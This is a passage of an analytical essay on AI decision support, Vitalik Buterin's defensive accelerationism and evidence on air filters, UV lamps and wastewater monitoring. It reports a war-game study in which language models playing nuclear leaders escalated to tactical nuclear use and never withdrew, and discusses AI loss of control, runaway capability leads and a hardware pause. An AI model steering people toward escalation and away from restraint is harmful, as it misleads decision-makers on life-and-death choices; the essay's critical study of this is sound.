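A more dangerous possibility is that the adviser's suggestions lean toward escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Even under acute pressure, the models at most reduced the level of violence, and none accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

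The models were playing leaders in a game where nobody could die, and a real leader can reject advice, so the results don't show that a president who consults a chatbot will start a nuclear war. Comparisons with people are also less alarming. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and with language models standing in for them. The two groups agreed considerably overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

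Still, the absence of withdrawal matters for decision support, because the tool is meant partly to suggest options. If it never suggests backing down, a hurried staff may not consider it either. An accuracy score would not reveal this fault, since everything else in the briefing could be accurate. Governments would need separate tests of what a model recommends, similar to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. They could also require the tool to make the best case for restraint every time.

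### Failures that information could not fix

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) offers some support for the 2021 diagnosis. Gilbert, who worked in the British government, has seen Downing Street officials settle a policy overnight, and thinks policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws. An AI adviser could ask more questions.

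The failure in Gilbert's main example is harder to fix, though. In 2014, Britain's justice ministry began a £3.7 billion reform that paid 21 private companies partly according to whether the offenders they supervised committed further crimes. The data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Probation staff objected, but the ministry went ahead quickly and without a pilot. The number of further offenses per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. People who worked in the field had already spotted the flaw that an AI adviser might have found, but the ministry didn't have to answer them.

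The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful test because governments failed in several ways at once. Some of the failures came from ignorance. In mid-March 2020, the British government's scientific advisers thought cases were doubling every five to six days, and a week later they revised that to three to four. In three weeks, 1,000 infections grow to about 14,000 if they double every five and a half days, and to 64,000 if they double every three and a half. Better tools could have helped by comparing Britain's sparse data with the course of the epidemic in Italy. It's less clear that better human forecasters would have helped. Recchia, of the University of Cambridge, considered whether governments should rely on superforecasters instead of scientific experts and found the evidence mixed.

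A tool that raises neglected considerations might have helped as well. On March 28, the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne. Scientists who study airborne particles disputed this, and the organization later abandoned the position. Such a tool could have prompted earlier attention to ventilation by laying out the case for airborne spread, if officials had been willing to reopen the question.

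Other failures came from rules about who was allowed to act. In early February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories test kits with a faulty component. Other laboratories could make their own tests, but they needed emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, which did not relax the requirement until February 29. In Seattle, a team led by the physician Helen Chu had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study. On February 25, the team began testing them for the new virus without permission and soon found an infected teenager who had not recently traveled. Officials later told the team to stop. Chu's team already had the swabs and could test them, so it needed permission much more than a forecast. A good forecast in January might have persuaded the regulators to change the rule sooner, but only if it had reached the few people with the power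 to do so.

Incentives were the hardest problem for a forecasting tool to solve. On February 7, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu. In public he played down the danger, and in March he told Woodward that he did so to avoid a panic. He already knew the virus was dangerous, and a more accurate estimate of how deadly it was would not have removed his reason for playing it down.

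Bad incentives can also ruin the forecasts themselves. In Wuhan, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, on January 3, 2020, for warning colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness. Forecasting systems depend on such reports, so if doctors learn to keep quiet, even an excellent system will give the government a reassuring forecast when a warning would be most useful.

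## Defensive accelerationism and its distrust of central power

When police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for a correct warning, the danger came partly from the people in charge, and better tools for them would not have removed it. Defensive accelerationism is a plan for a world in which that happens often. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, objected to the many plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope the group will use it wisely. He restated his alternative in *d/acc* in January 2025 and extended it that December in an essay called *Balance of Power*. The argument has five premises:

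1. Technology changes how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend.
2. Free and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy.
3. Where defense is hard, people fight until the strongest rules.
4. AI removes limits that used to keep rulers from controlling everyone.
5. Central institutions often cause the dangers that people expect them to handle.

Buterin concludes that people should build protection that works no matter who is in charge.

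Someone who favors differential technology development could accept only the first premise. Buterin describes d/acc as a re-branding of that older idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values, and the other premises explain why he wants that emphasis. He argues in *d/acc* that as long as attack stays easy, somebody can offer to protect everyone else and then stay in power permanently. For example, a national cyber shield might stop hackers but leave the public with a ruler it can't remove.

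### Mountains, water and grassland

The evidence that easy defense helps free societies is mostly geographical. Switzerland leaves a lot of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin credits its survival partly to skilled politics and partly to its mountains. His second example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long stayed out of reach of governments, as the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Buterin contrasts both with the Eurasian steppe, open grassland where he thinks people had to conquer or be conquered. He compares islands to Switzerland because the sea makes trade easy and invasion hard.

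Counterexamples are easy to find. Afghanistan and North Korea are mountainous too, but neither is considered a model of free government. The sea around Japan did not prevent military rule in the 1930s, and the Alps did not keep the French army out of Switzerland in 1798. The Dutch built a republic on some of the flattest land in Europe and flooded their own fields to stop invaders. This case partly supports Buterin, since the water did protect them, but a fairly free society created that defense rather than owing its freedom to the terrain.

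The Zomia example has a similar problem. In Scott's account, many of the hill people had fled valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labor and war. If people who disliked rulers moved to the hills, the hills would have few rulers even if the terrain itself had no effect on politics.

Survival can also mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. There are 100 communities in the mountains and 100 on the plains, and 30 in each place are free. Invaders conquer 20% of the mountain communities and 80% of those on the plains, regardless of whether they are free. This leaves 24 free and 56 unfree communities in the mountains, and 6 free and 14 unfree communities on the plains. In both places, 30% of the surviving communities are free, as before, so the terrain did not make them freer. Yet a historian who counted only free societies would find four times as many in the mountains.

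This is enough to support the modest claim that easy defense lets free societies survive, but not the stronger claim that it makes government healthier, because defenses protect whoever holds them. Buterin seems to recognize this in *d/acc*, where he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were excellent for defense, but the lords held them, and the peasants outside had to obey. The second premise therefore needs a condition about who holds the defense, which the geographical examples don't test.

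Buterin's better argument for the second premise, which doesn't depend on geography, is that defensive tools reduce the need for coercion. When the internet is more secure, governments have less need to invade people's privacy to chase individual hackers. When vaccines arrive quickly, there is less pressure to go after people for spreading a disease. The argument is plausible, although a government that has built a surveillance system to catch hackers may well keep it after the threat has passed.

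### What AI changes for rulers

Large empires used to leave their subjects some practical freedom because the ruler could not watch everyone. Buterin quotes the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", but admits that distance also let local bullies steal and oppress. In the twentieth century, modern transport made distance less of a protection. People were still protected by the limits on how much rulers could pay attention to, and he fears that AI will remove those limits, because software can read and interpret what no staff of officials could.

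He gives the example of OpenAI, which in 2023 served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or one for every 200,000 customers. By comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. Controlling people is harder than answering their questions, so the comparison exaggerates what AI can do for a dictator, but it shows roughly how much labor a surveillance state used to need.

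Rulers have also needed soldiers willing to obey them and an excuse to offer the public. People inside the system have prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open, but an army of robots would contain no such people. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., takes offense at something online at 11 and launches an invasion before midnight. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a friendly but critical response written two days after the essay appeared, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) said that he had largely missed this point about starting wars.

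Nielsen also pointed out that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they do not behave like the Stasi. This weakens the premise a little, because the ability to watch everyone does not produce a tyranny by itself. The usual explanations for the difference are that Apple has no prisons and that customers can leave, but he finds them only partly convincing.

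The fourth premise also fits the conclusion less well than it seems to. Encryption can hide a dissident's messages, but no technology on Buterin's list would stop a government's robots from entering the dissident's home. Buterin accepts that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain and says he doesn't want a world where everyone has to wear body armor. D/acc probably helps most against tyranny earlier, by preventing some of the emergencies that governments use to justify new powers.

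### Nine polls, a boardroom and a pandemic

Buterin asked his followers online whether they would rather let a single group have advanced AI ten years before everyone else or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran nine polls across three platforms, with the single group being a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Most respondents preferred the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin acknowledges that each poll was small but thinks the consistent results make up for it.

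Buterin's polls are weaker evidence than he suggests. Nielsen points out that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currencies, so one would expect them to oppose central solutions. Neither a larger sample of the same followers nor eight more polls would correct that bias. The respondents also had no third option, such as wide access to AI combined with better defenses, so the polls can't show support for d/acc. Many respondents may have rejected a monopoly in favor of a ten-year delay that would also need a strong central authority to enforce it, probably one with more power over researchers than any government has now.

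In November 2023, ten days before Buterin published, OpenAI's board tried to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin treated this as further evidence. The board was supposed to check a company that had to make money for its investors, but according to Buterin, it relied on secret information and refused to explain its reasoning until employees threatened to resign en masse. The employees sided with Altman, a billionaire, against the board.

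The crisis shows that a few people with unusual powers can use them badly. It is less clearly evidence against central institutions, because Altman was powerful too and the board was the check on him. Someone who saw the board lose could just as reasonably conclude that the board needed a firmer legal position and a duty to give reasons.

Buterin's main example of harm caused by central institutions is Covid-19. In *d/acc*, he cites government-funded research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization's failure to acknowledge airborne spread, and coercive distancing and vaccine mandates that caused a lasting political backlash. The World Health Organization's failure is the most convincing example, since one organization's mistake misled people in many countries at once. The research example depends on where the virus came from, which is unsettled. Even if it escaped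 from a laboratory, a world with more independent laboratories might see more escapes. Buterin considers the backlash against the mandates but not the infections they may have prevented.

During the pandemic, governments also ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, which is hard to imagine without central institutions. Buterin's cases show that these institutions can be a source of danger, a useful correction to the 2021 agenda, which hardly considered the possibility. To show that they cause more harm than they prevent, he would also need to count their successes.

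### Four kinds of protection

Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields. Macro physical defense keeps people alive when large systems fail, for instance by letting them manage without long international supply chains. Micro physical defense protects them from disease with vaccines, early detection and clean air. Cyber defense covers attacks on computers, where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is. Info-defense covers deception, where they often can't agree. Its tools include prediction markets and Community Notes, which adds a note to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve the note.

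Cryptography offers some of the clearest examples of protection without a trusted central authority. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A woman with a digitally signed passport could prove to a voting site that she is a citizen who has not voted yet, without showing which citizen she is. The site never learns her name, so nobody can steal it from the site or force the site to hand it over. However, a government still has to issue the passports honestly. A government that issued passports to 10,000 invented citizens could cast 10,000 votes with valid proofs.

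Other items on the list also depend on a central organization. Buterin praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war. A village with a Starlink dish needs no cable, but one company runs the satellites and can cut the village off. Starlink decentralizes where people can connect but leaves ownership and many of the decisions with that company.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had conceded that some cases are ambiguous, but he compared "defense" to "freedom", a word people find useful despite endless arguments about what it covers. The comparison seems fair for air filters, which are hard to attack anyone with, but less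 so for AI models that find software flaws.

Funding is a more practical difficulty. Safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they paid, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He complains that Buterin never specifies how markets should change.

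The 2025 essay tries to answer this with new ways of funding public goods. In the latest, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models compete to answer the questions the jurors don't, and the system combines the answers into a share of the money for each project. *d/acc* gives a good reason for keeping the questions small, citing a well-known study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. But deep funding only divides money that somebody has already provided, and Buterin admits that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are still proprietary.

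Nielsen's largest worry is that there may be no defense against some dangers. He calls these "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anybody could make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to discover them, and faster research makes their discovery more likely. Bostrom considers a similar possibility but favors much more centralization in response.

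### What decentralized groups do badly

Buterin is unusually frank about the weaknesses of decentralized groups, and his best evidence comes from systems he helped design. Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects around Ethereum, uses quadratic funding. Under the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. The organizers scale the amounts down to fit the available fund, but a project with many small supporters still receives much more than one that raises the same total from a single rich supporter.

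The method lets people signal that a project is good but not that it is harmful. Buterin observes that a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. After some Twitter influencers were among the top earners in one round, he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce what a project received. The organizers tried this in the next round, and many people hated it.

He concluded that crowds find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work. Mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government going wrong, and even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology reduces how often anyone has to decide who deserves punishment, but it can't remove the need entirely. Someone who keeps trying to poison a city's water remains dangerous even if the filters catch the poison each time, and a court is better suited than a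 crowd to judge that person.

Buterin's other concession concerns the balance of power among AI systems. Some opponents of a single world AI project would rather have many companies build many AIs, so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin finds the idea interesting but doubts that the balance would last. The Ethereum network has faced a similar problem with clients, the programs that its computers run. Several clients follow the same rules, but if most computers use the same one, a bug in it can disrupt the whole network. One client, Prysm, once had a share above 70%, which fell below 45% only because community members worked to reduce it.

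That effort succeeded where switching was easy, everyone could see the problem and nobody gained much from Prysm's dominance. None of these conditions is likely to hold for a company with the strongest AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin gave another reason a leader might pull away. The ratio between two AI projects stays constant if both grow exponentially at the same rate, but it grows if better AI speeds up the work on AI and makes growth faster than exponential.

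A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Let each project's capability *x* grow at a rate proportional to *x*², with the leader starting at 1 and the follower at 0.9. In suitable units of time, the leader's capability is 1/(1 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(1.11 − *t*). At first the leader is 11% ahead. When it reaches 10, the follower is at about 4.7, and when it reaches 100, the follower is at about 8. In the model, neither project learns from the other, whereas real competitors copy ideas and hire each other's staff, which slows the divergence. But if the leader kept its methods secret, the gap could grow much as it does in the model.

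*Balance of Power* responds by calling for diffusion, and in some cases mandatory diffusion, which means making those who are ahead share their technology or let others connect to it. The European Union's requirement of a common charging port for phones is a mild example. Copyleft software licenses go further, since anyone who distributes a modified program must publish its code. Both depend on authorities strong enough to enforce them against large companies. If the technology is dangerous, forced sharing also gives it to attackers.

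Buterin would not be satisfied even with a stable balance among superintelligent AIs, because he expects humans would end up as something like pets. *d/acc* therefore recommends AI that works as a tool, then closer links between people and machines, such as brain–computer interfaces, and finally a combination of the two. He wants an open-source movement to lead this work so that companies don't control what goes into people's heads. Nielsen is more pessimistic about how much open source would help. His web browser is open source, but in practice he has to accept it as it comes, because very few people have the skill and time to change it.

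### Too little time to build defenses

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his defenses would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AI might match people at most tasks in three years and far exceed them three years later. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and governments must also slow down bad technology.

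The difficulty is greatest for physical defenses. If building owners replace their ventilation every twenty years and choose good filters the next time, only 30% of buildings will have them after six years. Software can spread faster, but the unpatched PHP servers show that it doesn't always. The objection has become stronger since 2023. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that AI meant chatbots in 2024 and was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

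The first essay had no specific plan for slowing anything down, so *d/acc* supplies one. Buterin first explains why he is cautious about regulation. California's SB-1047 bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for about $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

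Buterin therefore starts with legal liability, which requires no one to guess in advance which models will be dangerous. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI system does and because making them pay would encourage tools that stay under a person's control. But users may be poor or anonymous, so he would also consider liability for the deployers who offer AI as a service and the developers who build it, since both have money and influence over how safe a model is. Open-weight models make this harder, because people can run them without a deployer and retrain them without the developer. He thinks this problem is manageable, partly because he expected the most powerful models to be closed.

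His most original suggestion is to hold the owners and operators of hacked equipment liable. If an AI system broke into a company's servers and used them in a catastrophe, the company would have to pay. Everyone with a valuable computer or laboratory would have a reason to secure it, whether or not governments had foreseen the attack.

This would spread defense widely, but the cost would also fall on people who can do little about it. Some owners of the servers without a PHP fix are probably no richer or better informed than the village choir. *d/acc* warns against putting liability everywhere and mentions the "little guy" who wants to innovate without fear of lawsuits. Exempting small owners would protect the choir, but it would leave many insecure machines for attackers to use.

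Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution saves society $10 million on average, so the company should take it. But if the company owns only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 on average. Unless the company cares about more than money, it will skip the precaution. If a disaster destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing.

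### The hardware pause

In case liability is not enough, *d/acc* proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one data center running without keeping all of them running, and a government could not quietly exempt its army.

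Buterin thinks a year of humanity treating the problem like a war could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He adds that liability and the pause are both temporary measures, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The pause is meant to give people time to build the defenses that the critics said would come too late.

The scheme would need to start early because hardware made before the rule would lack the chip. Consumer devices would not need one. If older hardware and consumer devices together supplied more than 10% of the world's computing power, refusing to sign could not cut the total by 90%. Governments would also have to supervise manufacturers and send inspectors, and a country that wanted to keep its machines running could try to make its own chips.

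Requiring three signatures makes a pause easy to start, perhaps too easy. If each body independently fails to sign in one week out of a hundred, through accident or disagreement, the chance of at least one unplanned stop in a year is about 79%. If each fails in one week out of a thousand, the chance is about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower the 79% to about 1.5%, but a deliberate pause would then require two bodies to refuse.

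This arrangement clearly brings back some central power. Nobody could get this protection without the three bodies, so it is not decentralized defense. Each body would also gain leverage, because it could ask for something in return for leaving the world's data centers on. And if governments appoint the people who sign, the arrangement depends on the kind of institution that Buterin distrusts.

Even so, the power to stop everyone is much narrower than the power to run the strongest AI. A corrupt official at one of the bodies could cause an expensive shutdown by withholding a signature, but could not direct an army of robots that way. The rule would also apply to all countries equally. *d/acc* contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. So Buterin seems to object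 less to central institutions than to giving them discretion over others. That position is more defensible than the slogan about not needing anyone good in charge, but it means that d/acc has no answer to short timelines unless central institutions work.

### Arguments with accelerationists and with a hero

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that rejects choosing which technologies to speed up and wants technological progress to go faster in general. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, promotes it under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon debated Buterin in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which the investment firm a16z reposted in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* They argued about whether anyone can or should try to steer AI progress. The e/acc side held that going faster is the only way forward, while Buterin argued that acceleration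 without care risks a loss of control.

Historical examples support Buterin's view that people can steer technology. His 2023 essay mentions the ozone layer, which is recovering because of the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved over decades as concern about climate change led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Nielsen adds that people have given up asbestos and other profitable technologies. But the best evidence largely shows central institutions doing the steering, which is awkward for d/acc because it distrusts central power. The Montreal Protocol is a treaty between governments, and public money helped make solar power cheap.

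Buterin also objects to the enthusiasm for military technology in e/acc circles. He could understand it in 2023, when American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine, but as a general policy it assumes that the strongest country will nearly always be on the right side. He also thinks decentralizing e/acc would not be enough. *d/acc* argues that if many people have powerful technology and attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector emerging.

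By late 2026, Buterin was making the same argument against Scott Alexander, whom he counts among his five greatest heroes. Alexander had criticized the idea that worried employees should quit AI companies and raise the alarm. He wanted to keep open a fallback called Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about safety build up a lead, pause when AI becomes really dangerous, make it safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin replied that this amounts to the same thing as open nationalism about AI: we are the good guys, so we should get there first.

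Buterin's test comes from Alexander's own older writing, which praised "asymmetric" weapons that work better for good people than for bad ones. Logical argument is supposed to be such a weapon, while violence works equally well for anybody. Racing for a lead is closer to violence, because a reckless company can do it as well as a careful one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes a related point, that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each might see the others as a danger, which would lead to an arms race. Buterin's alternative combines open access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

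Alexander and Buterin disagree less than it first appears. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Buterin's weekly signatures are a way to carry out the first choice. They disagree about what to do if governments refuse. Alexander would then prefer a careful company to lead rather than a careless one. Buterin would spread models and defenses more widely, which is safer only if the defenders who receive them can outpace the attackers who also receive them.

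## Distributed defense against pandemics and deception

Buterin argues that defensive tools reduce the need for coercion. In his 2023 essay, he imagines clean air and quick tests replacing "the sledgehammer of social compulsion" in pandemics. Against online deception, he favors Community Notes and prediction markets, which people are free to ignore. Most of these tools already exist, so both areas are good places to test his argument by checking how well the tools work and who has to keep them running.

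### The arithmetic of the 2042 outbreak

In the hypothetical 2042 outbreak in *d/acc*, people have filtered air and carry pocket air testers, which get an update to detect the virus about a day after scientists sequence it. The basic advice is to put on a mask if the tester beeps and to stay home after a positive test. About 60% of people follow it, nobody forces the rest to, and the outbreak is over two months later.

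Buterin doesn't give the other numbers, but invented ones show how this could work. Suppose each case would normally infect 3 other people and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. Suppose also that the 60% who follow the advice each pass on 60% fewer infections. Together they cut the spread by 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and each case infects

1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96

others, so the outbreak shrinks. If only 50% of people follow the advice, the figure is 1.05 and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases per round would have become about 665 at 60% compliance and about 1,630 at 50%. The break-even point is about 56%.

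With so little room for error, it matters whether people trust their testers. Suppose the virus is in one room out of 1,000, and a tester detects it 95% of the time but also beeps in 1% of clean rooms. Only about 9% of beeps would indicate the virus. People who had put on a mask for ten false alarms might well ignore the next beep, and compliance would drop just as the virus became common enough for the beeps to be reliable. Somebody would have to measure the testers' error rates and publish them, which is usually a job for a regulator or a standards body.

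The example depends even more on the assumption that cleaner air halves the spread.

### Air filters in care homes

The best trial in care homes found a much smaller effect than a halving of infections. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English homes to spend a winter either using portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, or carrying on as usual. The filters went in shared rooms and in the bedrooms of residents who took part. Staff kept the median resident's filter running on 97% of days.

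Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections over the winter, compared with 1.04 for residents without them. After adjustment for differences between the homes, the infection rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. The interval includes a worthwhile reduction of a quarter and also an increase, but not a halving.

The table below shows the 2042 example with smaller effects. It keeps the assumptions that each case would otherwise infect 3 people and that people who follow the advice pass on 60% fewer infections.

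| Cut in spread from cleaner air | Infections per case before anyone follows the advice | Share of people who must follow it to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the invented figure) | 1.50 | 56% |
| 36% (the most favorable end of the trial's interval) | 1.92 | 80% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 93% |
| 8% (the trial's central estimate) | 2.76 | More than 100%, so the advice is not enough |

This probably underrates filters, because the infection rate in one building differs from spread through a city. Staff and visitors bring in viruses they caught in places without filters, whereas in Buterin's scenario nearly every building has filters.

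However, filters can only remove what is floating in the air, so they do little about a cough at close range or a virus on someone's hands. If half of all infections came from air that had drifted across a room, and filters prevented half of those, the total would fall by a quarter. Hay and colleagues considered whether such long-range spread may be a minor route in care homes. They also considered whether the filters were too weak, but doubted that residents would accept the noise, cold air and cost of stronger ones. Because they didn't measure the air during the trial, they can't tell which explanation is right.

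### Ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs, so they could do the same job without creating cold drafts. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested them in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off in six-week periods. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be chance. A separate analysis of the trend over all 110 weeks found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2%. The researchers added that analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the study, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

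Much of the current hope is for far-UVC, a shorter wavelength of ultraviolet light. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that far-UVC inactivates many pathogens but barely penetrates the living cells of skin and eyes. Lamps can therefore shine directly into an occupied room, while older ultraviolet systems have to keep the light away from people.

A Danish study of far-UVC reported a large effect that is hard to believe. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. The home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections treated in hospital. The home with more lamps had 31% fewer, with a confidence interval from a 77% reduction to a doubling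 of infections. If the lamps caused the 88% reduction, the home with more lamps should have done at least as well. The homes were not randomly assigned, staff in the home with the 88% reduction cleaned the common rooms every day, and one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. The researchers call the results preliminary.

A French trial should be more informative because nobody in the homes could tell whether their lamps worked. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, all switched on, with hidden filters blocking the light in half the homes at a time. The two groups swapped after the first winter, and the second winter of the trial ended in April 2026. Public money funds some of this research, including $1.1 million that Research Nova Scotia (2023) added for a trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes.

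### Filters in schools

Schools have tested filters on many more people, with mixed results. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools (2025)* reports that in a randomized trial in Milan, purifiers reduced fine particles by 32% and absences by 12.5%. But Milan's air is notoriously dirty, so children may have missed less school because they breathed less pollution rather than fewer viruses.

In *HIFIVE*, Vieira, Bartell and colleagues (2025) put purifiers in 435 Los Angeles classrooms, with real filters in one school year and dummy filters in the other. Particles fell by 40% to 50%, but attendance did not change. The upper end of the confidence interval is a 0.3% rise in attendance. If attendance would otherwise be 93%, that is about 4% fewer absences, so an effect as large as Milan's is very unlikely there. The Los Angeles schools already had good filters in their ventilation systems, so the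 purifiers had fewer particles to remove.

*The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) reports a similar trial in 317 Nebraska classrooms. Absences due to illness fell in autumn and spring but hardly at all in winter, when a defense against respiratory viruses would be most useful. Overall attendance didn't improve.

CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms* describes a study that looked for the viruses themselves and found that purifiers in 200 American classrooms modestly reduced the variety of respiratory viruses but not exposure to them. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* explains that the comparison classrooms had equally loud machines without filters, so teachers and students did not know which kind they had.

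None of these trials tested Buterin's proposal to combine heavy filtering almost everywhere with masks and testing. They do suggest that a few portable filters per building won't halve the spread of disease. Filters may still be worth buying for cleaner air.

### Who pays for clean air

Air filters fit the definition of decentralized defense unusually well, but the people who most need one often can't decide to get it. In the English trial, 61% of the residents who had a bedroom filter or served as controls in the comparison homes lacked the mental capacity to consent, so someone else had to advise on their behalf. Care home managers decide whether to put filters in dining rooms, and school boards decide for classrooms.

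Cost also shifts the decision toward institutions. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, or up to £154 million for every care home in England. The Nebraska legislature paid for the trial there, and a California state agency paid for the one in Los Angeles. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped create, pays for filters, far-UVC research and vaccines on the condition that the work is open source. Others can't copy its funding model, because its money came from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency.

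Standard-setters matter too. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, publishes the ventilation rate that classrooms should reach. Lau and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly 70% of 220 classrooms in the Midwest fell short of it. A standard evidently doesn't ensure adequate ventilation without money or enforcement. Far-UVC lamps also need official limits, because a building owner can't judge how much ultraviolet light is safe for people's eyes.

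Buterin says Balvi took inspiration from the engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up water in the nineteenth century. The comparison is good, but it supports a different kind of organization from the one he usually favors. In London, a public board built the sewers with money from local taxes. The sewers protected even people who had never heard of cholera bacteria, without any orders to stay home. Clean air could work the same way and spare people compulsion during an outbreak, but probably only if a government had taxed them or regulated their buildings years earlier.

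### Sewage as an early warning

Wastewater monitoring depends even more on central institutions, although the public has to do almost nothing, not even visit a doctor or give a name. With many diseases, infected people shed traces of the pathogen into the sewer, so a laboratory can test one sample for a whole town. The Gentle Light's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease monitoring* summarizes American studies that found measles in sewage a few days before doctors had confirmed any cases in one instance, and about ten weeks before in another.

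A household can't test wastewater usefully on its own, because the useful sample is at the treatment plant. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a national system covering more than 1,300 sites and about 147 million people. State health agencies do much of the work. According to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), the health company Verily has handled more than 100 other sites under a CDC contract.

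The system's funding has been precarious from the start. According to the American Society for Microbiology, it has run entirely on supplemental funds, of which the CDC has sent states more than $500 million, and the CDC would have nothing left for the national program after September 30, 2026. Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) describes a proposal to cut annual spending from $125 million to $25 million, or from about 85 cents to 17 cents per person covered. Several state agencies told The Sick Times that they would continue testing after the fall in any case, but the sites under the Verily contract looked more vulnerable.

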